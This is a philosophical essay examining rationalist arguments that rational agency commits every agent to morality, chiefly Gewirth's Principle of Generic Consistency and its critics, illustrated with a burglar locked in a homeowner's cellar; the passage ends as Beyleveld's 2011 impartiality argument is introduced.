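# Does Rational Agency Commit Every Agent to Morality? The Arguments of Gewirth, Nagel and Other Rationalists

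## The question, and what a transcendental argument can prove

Rationalist theories of morality hold that moral requirements come from reason rather than from feeling, custom or divine command. Some rationalists make the stronger claim that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to respecting other people and cannot deny this without self-contradiction. Immanuel Kant gave the idea its modern form in the eighteenth century. Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), who taught at the University of Chicago, developed it step by step in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Thomas Nagel had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and Christine Korsgaard, Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas have made related arguments. If any of these arguments works, moral obligation applies to every agent, whatever that agent wants.

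The hard case is the amoralist, an agent who reasons well about how to get what she wants but sees no reason to respect others for their own sake. She need not be cruel or confused. She asks why she should be moral, and the usual answers do not persuade her.

One answer appeals to sympathy. But as Bernard Williams points out in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), a passing benevolence could move almost anyone, even an amoralist, to spare a child on a given occasion without giving them any general concern for ethical considerations. The answer also fails when the feeling does. A second answer appeals to reward and punishment. Williams sees nothing wrong with the form of the crude religious story, in which God rewards people for respecting others' interests, since this would give them a reason to do so. He thinks the world does not work that way, however, and an amoralist who agrees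 with him, or who expects to get away with it, has no reason left. The most sophisticated of the usual answers appeals to social agreement. In Plato's *Republic*, one speaker presents justice as a pact among the weak for their own protection. According to Williams, Plato objected that such a pact gives no reason to an agent clever, resourceful and persuasive enough to do without its protection, and he thought a defence of justice had to answer exactly that agent.

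Williams doubted that philosophers should be writing for the amoralist. Callicles, the contemptuous figure in Plato's *Gorgias*, stays to argue with Socrates only out of condescension. A real Callicles would probably leave, and it isn't obvious why a good argument would move him if he stayed. Williams cites Robert Nozick's "immoral man", who learns that something he accepts commits him to behaving morally and replies that, if he had to choose, "I would give up being consistent." Williams concluded that a justification of ethics mostly serves people who already live by it. Yet he left room for a more serious version of the project. A person inside ethical life can ask what reasons she would have for it if she assumed only that she acts and has desires and beliefs. If the idea of rational action alone commits her to ethics, then the amoralist is making a mistake, whether or not he listens to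 the argument.

### Hume's two obstacles

Two of David Hume's arguments stand in the way of deriving morality from rational agency. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morals start with statements about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He said that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer owes the reader a reason for thinking it follows from premises that do not contain it. Philosophers now call the ban on such inferences Hume's Law. It applies directly to arguments that start from agency. I need food in order to act, but nothing follows from that fact alone about what anybody ought to do.

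The other obstacle concerns motives. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume argued that reasoning discovers connections, above all between causes and effects, and that these matter only to someone who already cares about one of the things connected. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic does not give him that desire. Hume also held that desires do not represent anything and so cannot be false. He allowed that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or leads a person to choose means that will not produce the end, and even then the fault lies in the judgement, not the desire. He therefore concluded that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's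 *David Hume* states the consequence for ethics as a syllogism: moral distinctions can influence action, reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone. On this view, an amoralist with appalling purposes may have made no error.

Broadly Humean accounts of practical reason usually keep only the instrumental principle, which says that an agent who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. (Hume's own claim was psychological and contained no "ought". He observed that people become indifferent to an action when they discover that it will not bring what they want.) An amoralist can obey this principle perfectly, since giving up an end is always an option. Someone who wants to be in Rome but will not buy a ticket can give up the aim of being there. Gewirth builds on the possibility that some means are necessary for every end. If there are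 such means, an agent cannot avoid needing them by switching ends, and the principle requires something definite of anyone who acts at all.

### Arguing from the agent's own standpoint

For these arguments, an agent is a being that voluntarily does things to achieve purposes it has chosen and can ask what it ought to do. Falling downstairs is not acting, because it is not voluntary. A purpose is whatever the agent acts to bring about, and by acting for it the agent treats it as good in a very thin sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains this sense as "worth achieving", by whatever standard of worth the agent uses. A burglar treats his purpose as good in this sense, and so does a hedonist who eats and drinks as much as he can, knowing that it will ruin his health.

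The definition leaves out people who have no purposes. Williams (1993), in *The amoralist*, distinguished the defiant question "Why is there anything I ought to do?" from the same question asked by someone who has despaired and cares about nothing. He thought that the despairing person needs help or hope, and that it is very doubtful anyone could reason him into caring. The amoralist in these arguments is the defiant questioner, and all they assume about her is that she has purposes and pursues them.

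A rationalist can try to avoid both of Hume's obstacles by starting from a judgement the agent itself makes, such as "this purpose of mine is worth achieving", rather than from a fact about what the agent needs. That judgement is already evaluative, so the argument doesn't have to derive a value from a fact. Nor does reason have to supply ends, because the argument accepts whatever ends the agent already has. Reason only has to show which further judgements the agent must accept to be consistent. Gewirth called this the dialectically necessary method. A claim is dialectically necessary when an agent cannot reject it, from its own standpoint, without denying or misunderstanding that it is an agent.

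The manoeuvre is legitimate, but it limits what the argument can prove. Every line has an unstated prefix, "the agent must hold that...". If the intermediate steps are sound, the argument can move from "the agent must hold that its purpose is good" to "the agent must hold that it has rights". It cannot drop the prefix and conclude that the agent has rights without further argument. That would violate Hume's Law by deriving a conclusion about what ought to be from a fact about what agents think.

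### Transcendental arguments and Stroud's objection

Arguments of this kind are transcendental arguments, which also have a history outside ethics. A transcendental argument is an argument that a doubter must accept something because it is a condition of something they already do or cannot deny. In the schema of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, X is a necessary condition for the possibility of Y; Y is the case; therefore X is the case too. Y has to be something the sceptic will grant, so such arguments tend to start in the first person, with how I think, experience or act. The necessity also has to be stronger than that of a causal law, because a sceptic about the external world is unlikely to accept the findings of physics as a premise.

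Kant's reply to the philosopher who doubts that there is a world outside the mind is the standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* reduces it to roughly this:

1. I make judgements about the order in time of my own mental states (the pain came after the pleasure).
2. I could not do so unless I had experienced lasting things, independent of me, undergoing change.
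3. So there are lasting things independent of me.

The argument depends on its second line. Kant supports it by arguing that to place one state before another, I need something that persists across both. This can't be my sensations, since each of them passes away, and introspection shows me no permanent self. What persists must therefore be outside me. The moral versions replace judging time-order with acting, and the external world with respect for others. *The possibility of altruism* (2008), a study of Nagel's book of the same name, reads the book this way too. On this reading, Nagel takes it as given that people reason about what to do, and works back to what makes such reasoning possible.

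In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud published an objection that has shaped the discussion ever since. Whatever a transcendental argument claims as a necessary condition, he wrote, the sceptic can plausibly reply that it is enough if we *believe* the condition holds, or if it looks as though it does. Against Kant, the sceptic can reply that I may need to believe I am surrounded by lasting objects in order to organise my mental life, but that this belief is enough whether or not the objects exist. Stroud later generalised the objection. He could see how thinking in one way might require thinking in another, but he found it harder to see how facts about our thinking could require facts about a world independent of it. Showing this would mean crossing what he called a "bridge of necessity". A philosopher could close the gap by holding that the world depends on how we think of it (idealism),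 or that a sentence has meaning only if we can determine whether it is true (verificationism). But either doctrine would defeat the sceptic by itself, which would make the transcendental argument unnecessary.

Philosophers therefore now commonly distinguish ambitious transcendental arguments, whose conclusions concern how things are, from modest ones, whose conclusions concern only how things must appear to us or what we must believe. Robert Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, agrees with Stroud that these arguments support only modest conclusions, but rejects his reasoning. Stern says Stroud never explains why necessary connections between one thought and another should be easier to establish than those between thought and world, since both kinds rest on the same intuitions about what is possible. Stern's own worry is that a sceptic who distrusts her eyes has just as much reason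 to distrust those intuitions.

That second worry seems to me the more troublesome one for ethics, because retreating to a modest conclusion does not remove it.

Stern's worry also applies to transcendental arguments in ethics, even those with modest conclusions. An amoralist may grant that she acts and that she wants her purposes to succeed, but still dispute that this *requires* her to judge anything about rights. Most disputes over Gewirth's argument are about steps of this kind.

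If the steps do hold, a modest result may be worth more in ethics than elsewhere. A proof that we must believe in an external world is little comfort if there might not be one. But many moral philosophers do not think values are part of the world in that way, so for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there is no further fact that the argument fails to establish. A moral realist, who thinks there is such a fact, will be harder to satisfy. The argument still has a purpose if the anti-realists are right, because a person can think that values are not part of the world and also deny that other people matter.

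The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that Gewirth has shown at most that rational agents must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that all agents actually have them. Gewirth thought this modest result was enough for practice. He argued that what a rational agent ought to do is what it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do, and that this is what it logically must accept. His answer has force for an agent deciding how to act, because the agent has no other standpoint from which to find the principle false. It has less force for a victim, who wanted to have a right and learns only that her attacker cannot consistently deny that she has one.

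### Accepting a principle, being bound by it, acting on it

Suppose the burglar on the stairs listens to the whole argument and can find no fault in it. We could then draw three different conclusions, which writers on both sides fail to keep distinct.

- **Acceptance:** the burglar must accept a moral principle, in the sense that he contradicts himself if he rejects it.
- **Bindingness:** the principle binds him, so that he really ought not to rob the house, whatever he thinks about it.
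- **Action:** he will act on the principle and go home.

A dialectically necessary argument aims to show that every agent must accept a moral principle. Showing that the principle also binds every agent takes a further premise, such as Gewirth's claim about what a rational agent ought to do, or a general anti-realism about value. Someone could also defend bindingness without appealing to acceptance, by holding that moral facts apply even to agents who can consistently deny them. In *Supplement to Moral Skepticism*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2024) describes a related view on which neither choice is irrational when morality and self-interest conflict. The burglar would then do wrong without being irrational. Gewirth has to reject that view because he holds that the wrongdoer contradicts himself.

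A transcendental argument is even further from showing that anyone will act morally. "Must accept" means only that consistency requires acceptance. The burglar may never draw the inference, or he may draw it and, like Nozick's immoral man, accept the inconsistency. Even if he sincerely accepted the conclusion, he might not be moved to act on it. PhilPapers uses the word "amoralist" for a person who judges that she is morally obliged to do something but has no motivation at all to do it. The amoralist described above, by contrast, does not see why she should respect others in the first place. Philosophers dispute whether the PhilPapers amoralist is possible. Moral internalism holds that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in a rational agent. But that motivation could still be weaker than the burglar's desire for the silver.

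The distinction will matter most when assessing these arguments against Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want.

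## Gewirth's starting point: every agent needs freedom and well-being

In *Reason and Morality*, Gewirth set out to give a moral principle a rational foundation. He was opposing emotivism, the view that moral statements express a speaker's attitudes and are neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emotivism as dominant in analytic philosophy throughout the Cold War. Gewirth looked for his foundation in two features that all actions share. An agent controls what she does by her own choice, which he calls voluntariness, and she acts for some goal, which he calls purposiveness. Burglaries and rescues both have these features, so an amoralist has no reason to dispute them.

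A single agent, reasoning about herself, goes through six lines:

1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good, meaning only that it is worth pursuing.
3. There are things I need whatever my purposes are, namely freedom and well-being. So I ought to defend my having them, unless I am willing to accept damage to my ability to act.
4. So other agents ought not to take them from me against my will, and ought to help me keep them when I cannot manage alone. In other words, I have a right to them.
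5. I have that right simply because I am an agent.
6. So every agent has it.

Gewirth derives his supreme moral principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), from the last line. The PGC requires an agent to respect her recipients' generic rights as well as her own. Her recipients are the people her action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. The prefix "the agent must hold that..." still applies to every line.

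The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld divided the argument into three stages in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). Stage I ends with line 3, stage II with the rights claim in line 4, and stage III with line 6. Beyleveld notes in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that Gewirth did not mark these stages himself, but Gewirth endorsed the reconstruction in his foreword to the 1991 book. Critics have mostly attacked stages II and III, but stage I determines which rights the argument can establish, because the agent will later claim a right to whatever stage I shows she needs and will have to grant others the same right.

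### What Albert must accept

In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) works through the argument using an agent named Albert, with Brenda representing everyone else. In the burglary example here, Albert is the burglar on the stairs, and he has come to steal silver from Brenda, who owns the house.

Albert starts from "I do X voluntarily for a purpose E", where X is creeping up the stairs and E is having the silver. He doesn't need a theory of free will to say this, because for Beyleveld he acts voluntarily if he feels that he is the cause of what he does, even if determinism is true.

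Next, Albert must accept "E is good". Beyleveld means as little as he can by "good": Albert has a positive attitude to having the silver, the attitude is strong enough to get him up the stairs, and he does not feel compelled to have it. Albert may also believe that burglary is wrong. If "good" meant more than this, a guilt-ridden burglar would be a counterexample to the second line of the argument. But with such a weak sense of "good", it is hard to see how merely wanting some silver could make anything else worth having.

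From here, Beyleveld's version of the argument relies mostly on the instrumental principle. If Albert thinks he has to open a locked cabinet to get the silver, he ought to value opening it as much as he values the silver, or else give up the silver. He may do neither, since he might lose his nerve and still want the silver. Beyleveld stresses that the principle prescribes how agents should behave and does not describe how they always do. But Albert cannot reject the principle, because the point of acting is to achieve one's purposes, and somebody who sees no need to do what his purposes require has not understood what acting is. A Humean can usually agree with this reasoning.

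Albert can still get out of this by giving up the silver, but giving up a purpose doesn't help if he needs the same thing for every other purpose. Beyleveld calls a condition generic if lacking it has some negative effect on an agent's ability to pursue or achieve purposes, whatever they are, or would have such an effect if the lack lasted long enough. Food meets the second part of this definition, since Albert can rob a house while hungry but cannot keep carrying out plans if he never eats.

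Applying the instrumental principle to the generic conditions completes stage I. Albert must accept that he ought to defend his having these conditions, unless he is willing to accept damage to his ability to act in general. Beyleveld says that Albert "categorically instrumentally" ought to do this. The "ought" is instrumental because it serves Albert's purposes, and categorical because it holds whatever those purposes are. Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, adds that Albert must accept this "ought" to be consistent with the idea that he is an agent, so his reason for *accepting* it is not instrumental. If it were, he could ignore the "ought" whenever accepting it brought him no benefit.

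Suppose Brenda wakes up and locks Albert in the cellar. He must now think that he ought to get out if he can, even if he no longer wants the silver and only wants to go home. At this stage of the argument, he does not have to think that Brenda has wronged him, or that he has wronged her. Brenda needs freedom and well-being as much as he does, but so far that is just a fact about her, which Albert may use to guess what would frighten her into opening the door.

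Gewirth's own wording is a little stronger. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he replies to a critic, Martin Golding, and has the agent say "I must have freedom and well-being". He insists that this "must" is not a detached remark about means and ends. An engineer can say what a bridge would need without caring whether anyone builds it, but Albert in the cellar is advocating his own release. Gewirth relies on this "must" when he moves on to rights.

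### Freedom and the three levels of well-being

Gewirth groups the generic conditions under freedom and well-being, which correspond to the two features of action. Freedom, which corresponds to voluntariness, is an agent's actual ability to control her behaviour by her own informed and unforced choice. Other people can take it away by violence, coercion or deception, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists compulsive obsession and drug addiction among the things that destroy it. Albert would lose some of his freedom if Brenda locked him in her cellar, and he would also have lost some if he stole only because he could not control an addiction.

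Well-being corresponds to purposiveness and covers the abilities and resources an agent needs in order to succeed. Gewirth distinguishes three levels.

| Level | What the agent needs it for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Acting at all | Life, health, physical integrity and mental equilibrium, with the food, clothing and shelter that sustain them |
| Nonsubtractive | Keeping her present capacity for action undiminished | Not suffering theft, broken promises, malicious slander or unsafe conditions of life and work |
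| Additive | Increasing her capacity for action | Education, income, wealth, self-esteem, and virtues such as courage and prudence |

When conditions at different levels conflict, Gewirth ranks them by how necessary they are for action. One burglary can affect all three levels. If Albert steals Brenda's silver, he reduces her nonsubtractive well-being. If she had meant to sell it to pay for a college course, he also reduces her additive well-being, and if he hits her to keep her quiet, he attacks her basic well-being.

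Beyleveld treats such lists as illustrations and keeps them out of the argument itself. What an agent needs in order to stay alive depends on what kind of agent it is. Human beings need air of a certain composition, he points out, but an agent with a different biology might not. Peanuts are good food for most people and can threaten the life of someone with an allergy. So the argument requires only that there are *some* generic conditions, and the question of which concrete things count for a given agent belongs to the application of the PGC. Peanuts then cause no trouble for the principle's universality, because it protects a thing only in so far as that thing serves as a generic condition for the agent who has it. (Whether needing such things implies being able to lose them is a separate question.)

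The abstraction makes it too easy to slide from a narrow sense of "freedom" to a broad one. Albert's wish to get out of a cellar, for example, is much narrower than a commitment to liberty in general.

### Must an agent value being an agent?

Albert must be alive to rob anyone, so it seems he must value his life, at least as a means. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, denies that this holds for every agent. He borrows Williams's distinction between projects a person wants to stay alive for and projects she wants to pursue only if she happens to be alive. Giving one's children a good start in life is a plausible example of the first kind, and eating at every three-star restaurant in France is an example of the second. Regan sees no reason why all of an agent's projects could not be of the second kind. Such an agent would need to be alive to pursue her projects, but none of them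 would give her a reason to stay alive.

Regan's other case is Joan, who wants to be dead. In most circumstances she has to do something to bring that about, and she must be alive to do it. But if she were not alive, she would already have what she wants. So she need not value being alive even as a means, although it is a necessary condition of her acting for her goal. (This would not hold if she wanted, for its own sake, to die by her own hand.) Regan concludes that an agent does not always have to value what she needs in order to act.

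Beyleveld does not hold that every agent must treat its own agency as an end, a view that cases like these would refute. Albert may damage or end his ability to act without contradicting himself, as long as he understands and accepts what this will do to his purposes. Gewirth also regarded suicide as permissible. The clause "unless I am willing to accept damage to my ability to act" covers Joan, and it probably covers the restaurant-goer too if she really does not mind when she dies. The clause also matters later in the argument, when Beyleveld infers in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus* that agents can waive their generic rights because they value the generic conditions as instruments and not for their own sake.

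Gewirth sometimes seemed to make a stronger claim. Regan quotes a passage in which Gewirth says that an agent's well-being consists primarily of generic abilities, not particular purposes, and that preferring to smoke does not make smoking good for the smoker. Regan replies that if this means an agent should reject whatever reduces her general abilities, she should also refuse to become a great dancer, since the training rules out developing many other capacities. He calls this result ludicrous. Beyleveld's version avoids it because the dancer knowingly accepts the loss. The concession also does little to weaken the argument against the amoralist, who has plans and wants to stay alive to carry them out.

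### Only the freedoms one's own purposes require

Regan's main objection is more serious. Even if an agent must value the means to her own purposes, why must she value the means to purposes she does not have? Regan thought of this objection when he first read *Reason and Morality*, and he credits E. J. Bond and Jan Narveson with publishing versions of it in 1980.

Regan's example is Zeke, whose only aim is to glorify the god Baal by performing Baal's rituals. Zeke needs the freedom to worship Baal, but not the freedom to worship Marduk, a rival god whose cult he regards as an abomination. So even if Zeke claims a right to what he needs, and grants everyone else the same right, he has granted them only a right to worship Baal. Similarly, Albert might want the freedom to burgle houses and sell what he steals, but not the freedom to inform on his friends. The argument would then produce a different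 list of rights for each agent, instead of the general and equal rights Gewirth hoped to derive.

Gewirth replies that freedom is a general disposition, not a bundle of separate permissions. On this view, which Regan says Beyleveld defended at length in 1991, a person has a single ability to choose what she regards as good. Zeke uses this ability to choose Baal, and somebody else uses the same ability to choose Marduk. Zeke cannot value it for one use without valuing it for the other.

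Regan thinks this reply is hopeless for freedom under the law. Many legal systems have allowed the worship of one god and punished the worship of another, so a person can have one freedom without the other. The reply is more plausible for the psychological power of choice, but Regan rejects it there too. Baal may care only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke would then be content for the priests to move his limbs by electrodes in his brain, and he might welcome an irresistible compulsion to worship Baal because it would keep him from ever changing his mind. A person under such a compulsion is not free to worship Marduk. But Regan admits that such a person is not an agent either, so Zeke would be choosing to give up his agency, which Beyleveld allows him to do. The legal example is therefore stronger.

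Gewirth also says that agents claim freedom and well-being as *prospective* agents, with a future as well as a present. Zeke might convert one day, and then he would want to be free to worship Marduk. Regan answers by separating two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Whatever purposes an agent has, she regards those purposes as good.
- Every agent thinks: "My purposes are good, whatever they turn out to be."

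Regan accepts the first claim. The second claim does not follow from it and amounts to thinking that purposes are good because they are one's own. Zeke can consistently say that he would demand religious freedom if he became a Marduk-worshipper, and that he would be wrong to demand it.

When Regan presented the paper at a conference, a common objection was that he relied too much on zealots. He responded with the example of Zelda, who worships Baal but admits she might be mistaken. She wants to be free to follow Marduk or Ishtar if she changes her mind. But she thinks the worship of Dagon is so degraded that only brainwashing or dementia could lead her to it, and she has no wish to protect the choices she would make in that condition. Reminding her that she is fallible does not help, because she would be just as fallible after converting. Regan argues that many ordinary people rule out some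 way of life in this way, though not all the same one.

Gewirth could also reply that Zeke may not appeal to the special status of Baal, because every premise in the argument must follow from the concept of action. Regan objects that this method is Gewirth's and that Zeke never adopted it. Beyleveld's later, more careful formulation lets Albert keep any commitments that are consistent with what he must accept as an agent, but he may not use them to support or block a step that is supposed to hold for all agents. That rule is fair, but Regan can follow it, because his objection does not assume that Baal is the true god. He needs only to point out that the argument is missing a step between valuing what one's own purposes require and valuing what other purposes would require.

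Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, makes the most recent attempt to supply that step by appealing to prudence. For Aristotle, a prudent person thinks about what makes for a good life in general. Bauhn argues that a prudent agent knows her purposes may change and wants to be able to achieve the new ones. She will therefore see herself as a generic agent, one who wants to succeed in her actions whatever they are, and will value what every agent needs. This describes most people well, and probably Albert, who may want to run a pub in ten years' time. But Gewirth promised a conclusion that no agent could deny without contradiction, and Zeke does not contradict himself by refusing to provide for a conversion that horrifies him. Bauhn would have to show that indifference to one's possible future purposes is a failure of reason, and not merely unusual or unwise.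 Nagel argued for something close to this. Even then, Bauhn would not have answered Zelda, who plans for changes of mind but makes one exception.

Williams objected more generally that nobody is "a rational agent and no more", so a principle for agents as such would not bind anyone in particular. Beyleveld has a good reply. Albert cannot be the particular agent he is without being an agent, so whatever he must accept as an agent, he must also accept as the particular burglar he is. But this reply leaves open how much he must accept, which is the subject of Regan's objection.

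By Beyleveld's own definition, a condition is generic only if lacking it impairs an agent's pursuit of its purposes, *whatever they are*. A ban on worshipping Marduk does not hinder Zeke, so by this test not every agent needs the freedom to worship Marduk. Life, sanity, food and a working body pass much more easily, except for agents who are willing to lose them. Stage I therefore looks sound for these basic conditions but doubtful for a general liberty to live as one chooses, which Gewirth needed for a broad right to freedom.

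Confinement is an intermediate case. Albert needs the cellar door open because he wants to go home, whereas Zeke might perform his rituals as well in a cellar as anywhere else. But if Brenda kept the door locked, Zeke would depend on her for food and for permission to keep his altar, and he could not count on achieving any purpose she chose to prevent.

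## From needing something to claiming a right to it

At the end of stage I, Albert, locked in Brenda's cellar, has to think only that he ought to get out if he can. Stage II is meant to show that he must also think that Brenda ought to let him go and that he has a right to be released. Without this step, he has no rights-claim that stage III could extend to her. Three chapters of Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* address objections to stage II, covering fact and value, the social context of rights-claims, and whether agents must prescribe to others at all.

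### Gewirth's two derivations

Gewirth supposes that the agent denies having the right and tries to derive a contradiction. Gewirth restated the argument in his reply to Golding, who had published comments on one of his essays in 1981. In Albert's voice, it goes roughly like this:

1. I must have freedom and well-being.
2. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them.
3. Then I must also deny that other people ought to leave them alone, because the right and the duty go together.
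4. So other people may take them away.
5. So it is permissible for me to be without them.
6. But that contradicts line 1, so I cannot deny that I have the right.

The right in question is a claim-right, which puts a duty on somebody else. A liberty is weaker. If Albert were merely at liberty to escape, he would do no wrong by climbing out of the cellar window, and Brenda would do no wrong by nailing it shut. If he has a claim-right, she ought to leave the window alone.

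Golding replied that an amoralist can refuse to say "I have a right" without saying "other people may do as they like to me". The amoralist doesn't use the vocabulary of rights, so she neither asserts nor denies anything in it, and line 4 doesn't follow. Gewirth called this a very acute point. He had raised the same objection against himself in *Reason and Morality*, and he agreed that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without normative concepts altogether. His second derivation is supposed to show that no agent can do without them.

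Suppose gas is leaking into the cellar, and Albert will survive if he breaks the window and die if he doesn't. He must then think:

1. I ought to break the window.
2. So I ought to be free to break it.
3. So other people ought not to stop me.
4. I am breaking it only to stay alive, so other people ought not to interfere with my basic well-being.
5. They owe this to me, so I have a right to it.

Anyone who wants to live and is even slightly rational, including an amoralist, will accept the first line. Gewirth defends the last line by saying that although some duties are owed to no one, this one is owed to Albert because it rests on what he needs in order to be an agent at all.

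The middle step of the argument is weak because "I ought to be free to break the window" is ambiguous. It could mean that Albert's purposes require that nothing stop him, or that other people have a duty not to stop him. The argument needs the second meaning, but only the first follows from "I ought to break the window". A chess player in check ought to get her king out of danger, and she may need an empty square to do it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave her one. Albert can't abandon his life as easily as she can abandon the game, so his need is far more urgent, but that urgency doesn't give Brenda a duty not to stop him.

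### What makes a right prudential

Golding also said he had not grasped what a "prudential right" could be. For Gewirth, it is a claim justified by the claimant's own purposes or by the conditions for achieving them. Philosophers have long accepted prudential "oughts", such as "you ought to see a dentist", and Gewirth saw no reason to treat rights differently. Legal rights show that not every right has a moral basis. Marx had complained that the so-called rights of man were the rights of egoistic man, which suggests that the idea of a self-interested right was not new. At this stage, Albert claims his right because *he* needs his freedom, and he is still an amoralist.

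According to Beyleveld, the "most persistent and pernicious misunderstanding" of the argument comes from Gewirth's use of "prudential" in two senses. In one sense, the word describes what justifies a claim, namely the agent's need for the generic conditions. In the other, it describes a stage of the argument at which nobody has yet shown that Albert must treat what Brenda, as an agent, has to accept as though he had to accept it himself. Critics who confuse the two senses suppose that the whole argument rests on Albert's self-interest, and they object that Brenda's well-being may be of no interest to him. Beyleveld answers that Albert's needs determine only *what* he must claim a right to, and that he must claim a right at all because he would otherwise fail to understand what it is to be an agent.

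This helps explain how the argument could later go beyond self-interest. But it doesn't settle the question in stage II, since Albert might fully understand what it is to be an agent and still think that Brenda has no duty towards him.

### From "must" to "ought"

Gewirth's first derivation works only if "I must have freedom and well-being" contradicts "it is permissible for me to be without them". But "must" can state a requirement without a norm. A car must have fuel to run, yet no one does wrong by leaving the tank empty. Kai Nielsen criticised Gewirth in "Against Ethical Rationalism", published in Edward Regis Jr.'s collection *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism* (1984), and Beyleveld lists him among the critics who accuse Gewirth of confusing this non-normative "must" with an "ought". Golding made a similar charge, adding that the "may" in the conclusion is the "may" of moral licence. If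 Golding is right, the two statements are about different things and cannot contradict each other.

Gewirth replied that "must" and "permissible" are both normative and both prudential. Albert uses "must" to demand his release, and "it is permissible for me to be without freedom" contradicts that demand by the same prudential standard.

Golding did not see how such a demand could prescribe anything for Brenda. He compared it with a customer telling a waiter that he wants a cup of coffee. Gewirth replied by distinguishing prescribing *to* people from prescribing *for* them. The customer prescribes for the waiter, who accepts an arrangement under which customers give orders. Albert, like a slave demanding freedom from his master, prescribes to Brenda without supposing that she recognises his authority to demand anything.

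Gewirth can therefore answer the charge that his "must" is not normative, but only by judging every claim by Albert's own needs. By that standard, "Brenda may keep me here" is false, and Albert has to reject it. It may well be true by the standard of Brenda's needs, since she has a burglar in the house and the police have not arrived, and Albert can accept that too without contradicting himself. He only has to affirm that Brenda ought to let him go *by the standard of his needs*, which seems to add little to the fact that he needs her to. If a prudential right amounts to no more than this, every agent must claim one, but Brenda makes no mistake if she ignores it. If the right also implies that Brenda has a reason to open the door, Gewirth has not shown that Albert must claim it.

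### MacIntyre on rights and social rules

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre accepts that rational agents must want some freedom and well-being, but he objects to the introduction of rights. If I have a right to something, other people ought not to interfere with my having it. That does not follow from my needing it, however badly. Someone who claims a right because of certain characteristics must also grant it to everyone else who has them, whereas needing something involves no such commitment. By introducing rights, Gewirth therefore assumes much of what he still has to prove.

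MacIntyre explains the difference historically. He argues that claims to rights make sense only where socially established rules determine who is entitled to what, and that such rules have existed in only some societies. Gewirth admitted that English and other languages had no expression for "a right" until near the end of the Middle Ages, but he argued that people could behave in ways that involved the concept without having the word. MacIntyre agrees that the word is unnecessary, but he insists that the behaviour depends on particular institutions, and that claiming a right without them would be like trying to cash a cheque in a society with no money.

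Golding had similarly said that prudent amoralists could begin to speak of rights only after agreeing on rules for some joint task. Gewirth replied that slaves have claimed rights against their masters, and black South Africans against the defenders of apartheid, without agreed rules. These examples refute Golding's version but are less effective against MacIntyre, who can say that the slave had learned the concept of a right from a society in which some people already had rights.

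A better reply is that the argument barely depends on the word "right". Beyleveld first has Albert conclude that Brenda ought not to deprive him of the generic conditions against his will, and only then introduces "I have a right to them" as another way of putting it. People in a society with no notion of entitlement could presumably still understand "don't" and "you ought not to". This reply doesn't answer MacIntyre's more basic point that "I need it" does not imply "you ought not to take it", which doesn't depend on any claim about history.

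### Opposing interference without calling it wrong

Albert wants Brenda to open the door, but that does not give her a reason to do so. He may bang on the door, offer her money and threaten to sue, while thinking that she is doing what he would do in her place. He opposes his confinement as strongly as anyone could, but he does not think she is doing anything wrong. If these attitudes are consistent, an agent can accept everything in stage I and reject stage II.

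Beyleveld has several arguments against this. The most direct, in a 2011 article, starts from the fact that Albert cannot defend his freedom and well-being if he has already lost them. Reason can require him to do only what he is able to do, so he must think that he ought to *have* these conditions whenever possible. Brenda can deprive him of them, so he must think that she ought not to. In *Rights-Based Ethics* (2026), a collection edited by Marcus Düwell, Johannes Graf Keyserlingk and Philipp Richter, Beyleveld adds a condition. Addressing this "ought" to Brenda makes sense only if she can accept it without denying what she must accept as an agent. She can, because the instrumental principle permits her to respect Albert's needs while protecting her own.

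This shows that Brenda *could* accept Albert's demand, but not that she has any reason to. The direct argument also moves from what Albert ought to have to what Brenda ought to do, as Gewirth did in the window case.

Beyleveld's argument from attitudinal consistency, from the 1991 book, addresses the objection directly. Albert must be opposed to anyone's interfering with his generic conditions against his will. If he accepts that he has a right to them, he is committed to that opposition, whereas no other judgement about interference, such as that it is permissible, would commit him to it. So the judgement that fits his attitude is that he has the right. Beyleveld later remarked that nobody had commented on this argument.

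The argument does identify something odd about a prisoner who fights to get out while insisting that his jailer may keep him in, but the oddness can be explained without rights. Stage I already requires Albert to defend his freedom unless he is willing to lose it, and anyone who accepts that he ought to defend something is committed to opposing its removal. So Albert has a reason to oppose losing his freedom before he judges anything about Brenda's duties. Beyleveld would need to show that this reason is not enough.

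### Treating Brenda's need as one's own

In 2011, Beyleveld published a new argument for stage II that, he wrote, "surely constitutes a refutation of all scepticism" about it. He starts by supposing that Albert happens to be completely impartial, so that he gives Brenda's need for freedom and well-being the same weight as his own when deciding what he may do. Albert already accepts, from stage I, that he ought to defend his own generic conditions unless he is willing to lose them. Because he is impartial, he must accept that he ought to protect Brenda's as well, unless she is willing to lose them. To say that he must protect them, subject to her will, is to say that she has generic rights.

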